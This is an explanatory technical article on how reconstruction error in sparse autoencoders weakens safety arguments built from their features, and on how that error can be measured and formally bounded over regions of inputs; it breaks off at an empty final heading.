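# Sound guarantees despite sparse autoencoder reconstruction error: how its effect on behaviour can be bounded

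## What is reconstruction error, and what must a guarantee that tolerates it say?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of features a person can read. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by working out their internal steps. An SAE never rebuilds the activity exactly, and the part it misses is called the reconstruction error. This error is a problem for safety arguments based on the features, because the model computes with all of its internal activity and the features cover only some of it.

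For example, someone might argue that the model is not about to explain how to build a weapon because no feature about weapons is active. To turn that argument into a guarantee, they must make a true statement about the part of the model's activations that the features leave out, without being able to explain that part.

### From activations to features

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each of them. This vector is the activation, x. The model updates it in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update for a block as

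H′ = H + Attn(H), followed by H_new = H′ + MLP(H′),

where H collects the vectors of all the tokens. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every later block takes it as input, so it is the obvious place to look for what the model represents. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the vector has 768 numbers; in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096.

Single coordinates of x rarely mean anything on their own, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more features than it has coordinates, by giving each feature a direction of its own and letting the directions overlap. An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it works in two steps:

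f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies the activation function σ, which sets most entries to zero. The result f has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than activation coordinates. The GPT-2 autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff examined has 24,576 features. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, dᵢ, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant vector plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's entry in f.

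Designs differ mostly in σ. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. JumpReLU replaces everything below a learned threshold with zero and leaves the rest alone, while TopK keeps the k largest entries. Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty),

where the penalty is either the sum of the feature strengths or the number of active features, and λ sets its weight. (TopK can do without a penalty because it fixes the number in advance.) The two terms pull against each other. With more active features the autoencoder can rebuild x more closely, but the list gets longer and harder to read. So some error is the price of readability, and more training will not necessarily remove it.

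### The exact split

The reconstruction error is e = x − x̂. Rearranged, this is

x = x̂ + e,

which is exact, because it only restates the definition. It involves no assumption that e is small, or random, or unimportant.

The error e is not random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), linear maps from x accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors and 70% to 95% of the variance in their squared length. The paper also found that large autoencoders mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. The error is not always small either. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6% to 53% across layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

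### A running example

As a running example, suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions and length (norm) 100, and its reconstruction error has length 20. The error makes up 20²/100² = 4% of the activation's squared length, so most people would call the reconstruction good.

Suppose also that an activation x has a safety score w·x, where w is a fixed vector of length 1, and that behaviour is unsafe when the score is above 0. The reconstruction's score is w·x̂ = −5. Real models have many nonlinear layers between an activation and an output, which this example replaces with a single linear step.

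Because the decoder is a sum, the score splits into pieces:

w·x = w·b_dec + Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·e.

SAEs are attractive for safety work because a person can inspect the sum over features and see how much each readable feature raises or lowers the score. Here, that sum and the constant add up to −5. The remaining term, w·e, has no readable parts, and if it exceeds 5 the behaviour is unsafe.

### Why an argument from features is about a different model

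Let g denote everything the model does after the layer, so that the model's output is g(x). If someone replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and lets the rest of the model run as usual, the output is g(x̂). The output shift is the difference between g(x) and g(x̂).

An argument that uses only the features depends only on f, which determines x̂. It therefore gives the same verdict for two activations with the same f but different errors, even if the model behaves well on one and badly on the other. At best, it proves something about g(x̂), and so about a model that runs on reconstructions, which is not the model people deploy.

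Ladner and Althoff write that most interpretations of language models "are not direct interpretations of the model", because researchers derive them from a stand-in. In their extreme example, an autoencoder has constants so large that the same harmless features are active whatever the input. An audit of those features would come out clean and perfectly stable, even though the underlying model could be doing anything. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, make the same point about statistical guarantees. They call the model that runs on reconstructions a proxy, and note that a bound on how badly the proxy performs certifies only the proxy, not the original model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats graphs of interacting features as hypotheses about a computation that experiments still have to check.

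None of this makes feature arguments worthless. It means they need a second step, from x̂ back to x.

### What makes a guarantee sound

A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. In practice, sound methods are usually incomplete, because checking a property of a neural network over a whole set of inputs is NP-hard and complete methods don't scale.

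A certificate is a checkable computation showing that a stated property holds, either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability. Some papers use the word more narrowly. In the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), for example, certification produces a radius around one input within which the model's classification cannot change.

The margin is how far a score lies from the threshold at which the decision would change. In the running example the reconstruction scores −5 and the threshold is 0, so the margin is 5. To compare a margin with a movement of the activation, one needs to know how strongly the output responds. A Lipschitz constant of a function g is a number K such that

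‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖ for all a and b.

Moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. For the linear score w·x, the smallest such K is the length of w, which is 1. Finding a K that is both correct and small is much harder for a deep network.

These notions fit together in the standard robustness check, which *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) sets out: a classifier's answer cannot change within distance ε of an input if the top score beats every other by more than the Lipschitz constant times ε. The paper also explains how such a check can be unsound. Verifiers often reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round, so a verifier can certify an input even though the real network classifies a nearby one differently. The repair keeps the proof about the idealised network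 and adds a separate bound on how far the rounded outputs can stray from the exact ones, at every input within ε as well as the one under test. An SAE guarantee has to do much the same, with the reconstruction in place of the idealised network, but the discrepancy it must bound is far larger than rounding error.

A sound bound is called vacuous if it is too weak to be useful. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a "null proof", which involves no work, is enough to establish a vacuous bound, such as an accuracy of at least 0%. The threshold for a non-vacuous bound depends on the quantity being bounded. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, who bound a language model's average prediction loss from above, count a bound as non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same probability.

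### One input, every input, or most inputs

How hard the step from x̂ to x is depends on which inputs the guarantee covers.

If the claim is about one input that someone has already run, the error can be computed exactly and no bound is needed. The activation x is on record, one pass through the autoencoder gives x̂, and subtracting x̂ from x gives e. In the running example, w·e is then a known number. If it is 2, the true score is −3 and the behaviour is safe. If it is 6, the true score is 1 and the conclusion drawn from the features was wrong.

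Interpretability researchers often add the reconstruction error back. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reconstruct an MLP's output instead of the activation itself. For a fixed prompt, they add the errors back as extra terms, so the corrected replacement model's outputs exactly match the original model's. They warn that the two models can still have different mechanisms and respond differently when perturbed. The correction also applies only to that prompt, because the error e is a different vector on the next one. For this reason, Ladner and Althoff think that patching individual inputs partly defeats the purpose of looking for a mechanism.

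A claim about every input in a set is much stronger. In the example, the claim would be that w·x is below 0 for every activation x in the set X. X might contain everything that results from swapping words in a sentence for their synonyms, which is roughly what Ladner and Althoff use. There are too many combinations to list, so they work with a continuous region that contains them all. The error is then a set of vectors, one for each member of X, and nobody has computed most of them. Testing can refute such a claim by finding one bad input, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

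The remaining kind of claim concerns a probability distribution over inputs. It can limit how often something goes wrong ("at most one prompt in 10,000 from this distribution scores above 0") or bound an average, such as accuracy or loss. Sometimes the distribution is known exactly. For example, Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny models that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, with all sequences equally likely. There are only about 16.8 million such sequences, so one could also find the exact accuracy by running a model on all of them.

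We can't write down the distribution of real text, so we have to sample from it. This adds a second probability, the chance that the sample is misleading. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's guarantee, for example, bounds the average loss over the unknown distribution, and the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test data. Such a guarantee allows some failures by design. It also no longer holds if deployment inputs come from a different distribution, as can happen when an attacker deliberately chooses unusual prompts.

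A guarantee that is based on the features and tolerates reconstruction error requires proving that the reconstruction is safe by some margin, and that the error shifts the output towards the unsafe side by no more than that margin. Both proofs must cover the same inputs. For example, proving that w·x̂ is at most −5 on all of X but only measuring w·e on a few thousand samples does not give a guarantee for all of X.

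### Why a small average error is not enough

An SAE's reconstruction error is usually reported as an average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives the standard definition of the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the average of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. A low value does not justify ignoring the error, because the average can be low even when the error on some activations is large.

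An average error can hide rare inputs with much larger errors. If the 400 in the running example (20²) were an average squared error over many inputs, one input in a hundred could have an error of length 100, as long as the activation itself, provided the other ninety-nine had errors of about 17. A claim about every input that relied on the average would fail on that input. The true average over a distribution does limit how often very long errors occur, but this is little help when an error of ordinary length, 20, already exceeds the margin of 5. Whether the score crosses zero then depends on the direction of e, and the average length gives no information about direction.

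A high explained-variance score can hide large errors in some directions. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values, and most of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores highly almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the overall figure understated the error there by a factor of about 890. If the safety direction w lies mostly outside the dominant one, the relevant number is the 33%, which the published score does not show.

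The average is also taken over ordinary text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that inputs unlike the training data, such as jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and text with typos, activate more features and often have a larger reconstruction error. They attribute this to the autoencoder having learned the usual patterns of activation, which leaves it with no short description for an unusual one. This is a problem for safety because a guarantee would be most useful on these inputs.

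Even when the error in an activation is known exactly, its effect on the output still has to be determined. He and colleagues state that explained variance does not account for the error's downstream effects. In their autoencoders for Qwen3 models, allowing more active features barely changed the explained variance but generally preserved more of the model's performance when reconstructions replaced the original activations.

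### Three ways to supply the missing step

Researchers have tried three approaches. The first treats the error as the worst perturbation its size permits and checks that the conclusion still holds. Ladner and Althoff have taken a first step by certifying how large the error can get over a region of inputs. The second writes the explanation as a proof about the model's performance and sets every unexplained part to its most damaging value, so gaps in understanding make the proof longer or the bound weaker. Gross and colleagues introduced this approach, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends it to learned dictionaries of features, though its bounds for whole models are so far vacuous. The third bounds how often, or how much on average, the error changes the output, without guaranteeing anything about every input. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal take this approach.

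## How far does the error move a model's output in practice?

The direct way to measure the output shift is to run a model twice on the same text, once as usual and once with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x, and compare the results. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so researchers often compare the two runs by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

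KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) is the original model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the probability after the substitution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Experiments of this kind can't prove a guarantee, but they do rule out some convenient assumptions about e.

### Is the error like random noise?

The error e can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same length does. In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested the smallest GPT-2, using autoencoders for the residual stream with 32 features per activation coordinate. Over 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions. He then did the same with random points at the same distance from x. Gurnee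 called the reconstruction errors pathological because, depending on the layer, they produced an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did.

Three simple explanations do not account for the gap. The whole distribution of divergences had shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens were not responsible. The gap stayed above a factor of two when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation, so it did not come from errors accumulating across tokens. It also remained after a correction for autoencoders' tendency to return vectors that are too short. The gap was smaller, a factor of 0.9 to 1.7, for autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers.

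The discussion that followed produced three other explanations. The first was that later layers read an activation along particular directions and filter out small changes in each. A random vector in hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so it changes each reading very little. If an autoencoder gets a real feature's strength slightly wrong, the whole error falls along one of these directions. This would be mildly good news for SAEs, because their errors would lie along directions the model uses. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then do worse than nearly all random points, but many did about as well as a typical one and others did far worse. The second explanation was that the sparsity penalty makes autoencoders drop features that are active very often. The third was that the comparison was unfair, because real activations vary much more in some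 directions than in others and the random points did not reflect this.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, followed up the third suggestion. An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline had moved x towards a randomly generated activation with realistic statistics, but that direction contains −x, so it partly measured the effect of deleting the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved x along the difference between two other activations, either two real ones or two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They confirmed Gurnee's original result for fully random directions, but the reconstruction error was no longer abnormal against the new baselines. The average divergences were nearly the same at layer 6 and fairly close at most other layers, with considerable variation.

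This is a good defence of SAEs, but it does little to support a guarantee. The reconstruction error looks normal only when compared with perturbations that also move the output much further than isotropic noise (noise with no preferred direction). In the running example, an isotropic error of length 20 in 1,000 dimensions would typically change the safety score by about 20/√1000 ≈ 0.6. A margin of 5 would be about eight standard deviations, so we could ignore the error. But if the error favours directions that affect the output, this calculation fails, and the score could change by as much as 20.

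The length of the error is also a poor predictor of its effect. Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors and found that the average divergence usually stayed low at first, then rose roughly linearly. They also tested end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output distribution instead of the activation. The errors from these autoencoders are long but change the output little until the perturbation reaches a length of about 50, when the divergence rises sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A small output shift at one length therefore doesn't show that the shift will be small at twice that length.

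The reason for the flat stretch is unclear. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features with realistic statistics. GPT-2 responded to these more as it does to real activations, but they lacked the flat stretch that surrounds real ones. So even a correct list of features with plausible strengths seems to leave out something that affects how the model reacts to small errors.

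### The error depends on the input

A weaker assumption than isotropic noise is that the error may favour some directions but is independent of the input. The regressions by Engels and colleagues are strong evidence against this, because a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. These two figures are easy to confuse, but the second covers only the size of the error, not its direction.

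The researchers fitted two regressions on the activation x. One uses a matrix to predict every coordinate of the reconstruction error e, and the other uses a single list of weights to predict the squared length of e. They fitted each regression on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The length prediction can identify which tokens the autoencoder reconstructs badly, but not the direction of the error.

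"About half" is also a loose summary of the range given earlier, 15% to 72%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the statistic averages the fit over coordinates with different variances, so it is not necessarily the share of the error's total variance that the activation predicts. Any value well above zero would still rule out independence.

To see how bad dependence can get, suppose the autoencoder in the running example has no feature along the safety direction w, so that w·x̂ is −5 for every input. The true score is w·x = −5 + w·e, which gives

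w·e = w·x + 5.

The activation now completely determines the relevant part of the error, which exceeds the margin of 5 exactly when the behaviour is unsafe. Someone who assumed that e was independent of x could test thousands of safe inputs, find small errors on all of them, and still be wrong about every unsafe one. No one has shown that real autoencoders miss safety directions in this way, but Engels and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces, which is the same kind of failure.

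They call the part of the error that the matrix can't predict nonlinear error. To test whether it is harmless noise, they took autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, added either the predictable part or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, and measured how much of the lost predictive performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the predictable part. The nonlinear error therefore damages the model's predictions about as much as one would expect from its length, so an argument about the error's effect can't ignore it.

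The remainder seems to differ in kind from the predictable part of the error. New autoencoders trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and their features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest and come from a single starting autoencoder.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) compared an SAE with a sparse replacement for attention layers on about 10,000 tokens in the small model Pythia-160M. It found that the lengths of their error vectors were correlated across tokens. One possible explanation it gives is that sparse dictionaries in general don't match the way models represent data. If so, checking one dictionary against another provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because both may fail on the same inputs.

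### Will bigger dictionaries remove it?

More features do reduce the error, but apparently not to zero. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317),

where m is the number of features. With 16,384 features this comes to about 31%, and with a million it comes to about 22%. The second term vanishes as m grows, which leaves 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond any autoencoder in the study, and the survey rightly warns that it isn't a proof that the error is irreducible for every method.

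The nonlinear part seems to account for much of the floor. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, so the extra features reduced only the predictable part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active features cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

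Training the autoencoders on a narrower range of text helps more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis with autoencoders trained only on clinical text, again for Gemma 2 9B. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose autoencoders, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. This is encouraging for a guarantee about a narrow application, but such a guarantee would cover little of a general-purpose chatbot's behaviour, because its users can type anything.

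### Measurements on current dictionaries

The experiments above mostly concern dictionaries from 2024, and training methods have improved since. By the usual measure, recent SAEs do very well. That measure is loss recovered,

(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where each L is the model's average prediction loss and "ablated" means that someone has replaced the activation with zeros or with its mean. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives values between 0.98 and 0.997 for autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B.

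These autoencoders used between roughly 980 and 1,990 active features per token, far too many for a person to read, while the comparisons by Engels and colleagues mostly used about 60. A score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the output is 99% the same, because the score is relative to the increase in loss from deleting the activation, which can be very large. If the original loss were 2 and the ablated loss 12, a score of 0.99 would still mean a loss of 2.1. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so the rest of the distribution can change without affecting the score.

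Replacing one activation is also an easier case than replacing many. A safety argument that traces a computation through the whole model needs readable features at every layer, and errors at earlier layers then affect later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones. With 10 million features, the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. The original model had got these prompts right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. Attention layers still ran as normal, and replacing those too would add more error. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic,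 the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

Adding the errors back makes the replacement model's outputs match the original's on a fixed prompt, but the two models respond differently when perturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

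The researchers also measured how much of the computation on a prompt passes through the errors. Their replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through features and never through an error term. It was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. These are averages, and some prompts are worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one scrambled request for password-stealing software, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

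The most recent figures are not much better. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best version chooses 360 active features per token across the whole model, instead of a fixed number per layer. It left 27% of the variance unexplained on average, and close to 40% in some middle layers. Its replacement score was 0.617, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's score because the model and prompts differ. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features.

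Their comparison also shows that leaving more variance unexplained does not always give the errors more influence on the output. JumpReLU, an older design, left the most variance unexplained of the four they tested (32%) but had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths to the output that avoid the errors.

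*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers split a model's internal vector for a concept into two parts. They built one part from directions that strongly affect the output, and it held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for the matching part of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%. The experiment didn't test whether SAEs miss the influential part, but an error of 4%, as in the running example, would be large enough to contain most of it.

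Even if the outputs agree closely, an explanation of how the model reaches its answer may be wrong. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, found in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives matching outputs. Common sparsity penalties can reward this unfaithful representation. The mismatch could be acceptable for a guarantee that concerns only outputs, but not for one that relies on the model's reasoning.

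These scores are all averages over sampled text, and some samples exclude awkward cases. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, discard tokens whose activations are more than 20 times the average length, in both training and evaluation. Almost all of these are the first token of a sequence. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing dictionaries, but a guarantee about every input would have to cover first tokens, since every prompt has one. Even without exclusions, these averages don't bound the error's effect on the worst input. Such a bound requires a calculation over the whole set of inputs, such as Ladner and Althoff's certified error sizes.

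## Can the size of the error be bounded for every input in a region?

The error can be bounded for a single layer and a small region of activations, though the bounds are often large. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff computed such bounds for autoencoders and transcoders from five model families: GPT-2, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 (one small model from each), Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's small reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They believe these are the first formal guarantees for the mechanistic interpretability of large language models.

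They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a region if every activation x in the region satisfies

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. With δ = 1, for example, no coordinate of the error e exceeds 1 anywhere in the region. For a transcoder, the same inequality compares its output with the MLP's. Ladner and Althoff count an autoencoder as faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they set no threshold.

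The smallest δ for which the inequality holds, δ*, usually takes too much computation to find exactly. Instead, a proof gives an upper bound on δ*, and an attack on the autoencoder gives a lower bound.

### Building the region

Ladner and Althoff built the regions from paraphrases of sentences in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences and kept 200 for testing. In each sentence they picked a target word with many meanings and reworded only what came before it, because later words cannot affect the activation at the target. A minor rewording swaps one word for a synonym, a medium one swaps all the content words before the target, and a major one is a language model's rephrasing of the sentence.

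They ran every version through the model, recorded the activation at the target word, and noted the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges define a box. If two versions gave the activations (4, 1) and (6, −1), the box would be all points with x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between −1 and 1. It would also contain (6, 1), which neither version produced. Boxing synonyms this way is a standard technique. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes it for word representations at a network's input.

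The errors for the recorded paraphrases can be computed directly, so the proof adds information only about the other activations in the box. Ladner and Althoff do not show that a wording they never ran would produce an activation in the box, so the certificate does not yet bound the error for new wordings.

### Bounding the difference directly

Subtracting the range of x̂ from the range of x gives a sound but loose bound on e = x − x̂, because it lets the two vary independently when x determines x̂. In the textbook's extreme example, a network that adds x to −x always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic on inputs between 0 and 1 gives an output range of −1 to 1.

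Ladner and Althoff avoid this by building a difference network with two parallel branches. For an SAE, one branch passes x through unchanged and the other computes x̂. For a transcoder, the branches are the MLP and the transcoder. The network then subtracts one branch's output from the other's, and a verifier called CORA bounds the difference. CORA placed sixth of 13 tools in the competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

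CORA represents sets of activations as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators, and it contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1.

A box is the special case in which each generator points along one coordinate. Both branches of the difference network use the same β values, so any terms the branches share cancel when the verifier subtracts one from the other.

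Zonotopes pass through linear layers exactly, but a ReLU activation can require an approximation. If a ReLU's input is positive everywhere in the region, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is negative everywhere, the output is 0. If the input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier encloses its graph in a strip with slope λ = u/(u − l) and vertical height u(1 − λ). Each undecided ReLU therefore adds one generator to represent the approximation error, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains.

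### An example in two dimensions

Take the box from above, with x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Suppose the autoencoder has two features, f₁ = ReLU(x₁) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂), and reconstructs

x̂₁ = 0.9 f₁ and x̂₂ = f₂ − 0.5.

This case is simple enough to solve exactly. Since x₁ is always positive, e₁ = 0.1x₁, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The other error, e₂, is 0.5 when x₂ is positive and x₂ + 0.5 when x₂ is negative, so e₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The true δ* is 0.6.

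Now try plain intervals. The reconstruction x̂₁ ranges from 3.6 to 5.4, so subtracting the ranges gives

e₁ ∈ [4 − 5.4, 6 − 3.6] = [−1.4, 2.4].

Likewise, x̂₂ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so e₂ ∈ [−1.5, 1.5]. This proves δ = 2.4, four times the true value.

With zonotopes, write x₁ = 5 + β₁ and x₂ = β₂. The first ReLU changes nothing, so

e₁ = (5 + β₁) − 0.9(5 + β₁) = 0.5 + 0.1β₁,

which gives the exact range, 0.4 to 0.6. The second ReLU is undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 0.5 and the strip is 0.25 + 0.5β₂ + 0.25β₃. Therefore

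e₂ = β₂ − (0.25 + 0.5β₂ + 0.25β₃) + 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.5β₂ − 0.25β₃,

which lies between −0.5 and 1. This proves δ = 1. It is much better than 2.4, but still above 0.6 because of the undecided ReLU.

Splitting the box at x₂ = 0 and checking each half separately would remove the rest of the excess, since the ReLU is a straight line on each half. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use such splits and try to discard parts of the region they have already proved safe, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially. Real autoencoders have far too many undecided features to split on all of them. At layer 6 of GPT-2, an average of 74 features are active on the original test sentence, but about 8,430 are active somewhere in its box, so more than 8,300 switch on or off within it.

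### Finding the smallest provable δ

A direct calculation would also have to carry a very large zonotope through the dictionary, with an extra generator for each undecided feature. Ladner and Althoff avoid this by using the fact that the region is a box and the encoder is linear. Simple interval arithmetic then gives the exact range of every feature's input, and these ranges fix the slopes of all the strips in advance. The encoder, slopes and decoder can be multiplied into a single matrix M, which for GPT-2 is only 768 by 768. The enclosure of the error becomes

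e ∈ (I − M)x + B,

where I is the identity matrix and B is a box that collects the constants and approximation errors. For GPT-2 this cuts the time and memory for the autoencoder by a factor of about 32, the ratio of features to activation coordinates. A typical sentence and layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop with a graphics card.

The verifier can only check whether a given δ is provable, so Ladner and Althoff search for the smallest one that is. They usually start at 100, then halve δ after each success or double it after each failure until they have one value that works and one that doesn't. From there they keep trying the geometric mean of the two, because δ can vary over several orders of magnitude. They allow 12 attempts of up to 10 seconds each. A timeout counts as a failure, which can make the final bound looser but never false.

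The lower bound comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. It starts from a random point in the box, repeatedly moves in a direction that increases the largest error, and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it. δ* is at least as large as any error the attack finds. In the example above, a successful attack would reach x₁ = 6 and find the error of 0.6. The attack can reach activations that no sentence produces, so a high lower bound doesn't show that a user could cause the error.

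Ladner and Althoff used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check the steps they added to the verifier. This check doesn't cover CORA's own code or the rounding errors discussed earlier, though these errors are tiny compared with most of the bounds below.

### How large are the bounds?

For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, the certified bound on the worst-case error is typically below 1. Ladner and Althoff found that paraphrasing the input changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. This is encouraging, but an error of that size is not negligible.

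The bounds get worse in later layers in all five families. The errors found by attacks grow too, so the verifier's weakness can't be the only cause. Ladner and Althoff suggest that later layers make more complex connections, which current autoencoders fail to capture. However, δ is an absolute number, not a fraction of the activation's size. Every block adds to the residual stream, so some of the growth may come from larger activations. Differences in activation size may also affect comparisons between models, such as their finding that the autoencoder for R1-Distill-Qwen is about ten times less faithful than the one for Llama.

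The gap between the attack and the proof also depends on the activation function. It is wider for the Llama and Qwen autoencoders, which use TopK, and for the Gemma autoencoders, which use JumpReLU.

TopK is hard to bound because whether a feature stays active depends on all the others. The verifier first computes the range of each feature's strength before selection. The threshold a feature must pass lies between the K-th largest lower end and the K-th largest upper end of these ranges. Features whose ranges lie entirely above this band are always on, those entirely below it are always off, and the rest are undecided. If K′ places remain after counting the features that are always on, the verifier adds up the K′ most extreme contributions that undecided features could make to each coordinate of x̂. The features used can differ between coordinates, although only one set is active at any real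 activation.

The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features and K = 32. At layer 1, Ladner and Althoff obtained these medians:

| Rewording | Undecided features | Largest error found by attack | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Major | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

For major rewordings, the verifier can determine the status of only 35 features. The bound is still finite and fairly small because at most 32 features can be active at once. However, it is about ten times the largest error found, compared with four times for minor rewordings.

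JumpReLU causes a different problem because a feature's output jumps from 0 to its threshold θ when the input passes θ. Any strip that contains the graph must be at least θ high at that point, however small the region is, whereas a ReLU's strip gets thinner as the region shrinks. JumpReLU therefore has no Lipschitz constant, which is why *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) excludes it from its theory. The learned thresholds in Gemma 2 2B also seem to rise with depth, which makes the jumps larger.

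This is partly due to the autoencoders themselves, whose outputs really do jump. When a TopK feature falls out of the top k, its whole contribution disappears at once. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies features that drop out when a paraphrase lifts a competing feature from just below the cutoff. The verifier overstates the effect of these jumps by treating them as if they could combine in the most damaging way.

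### Training an autoencoder for verification

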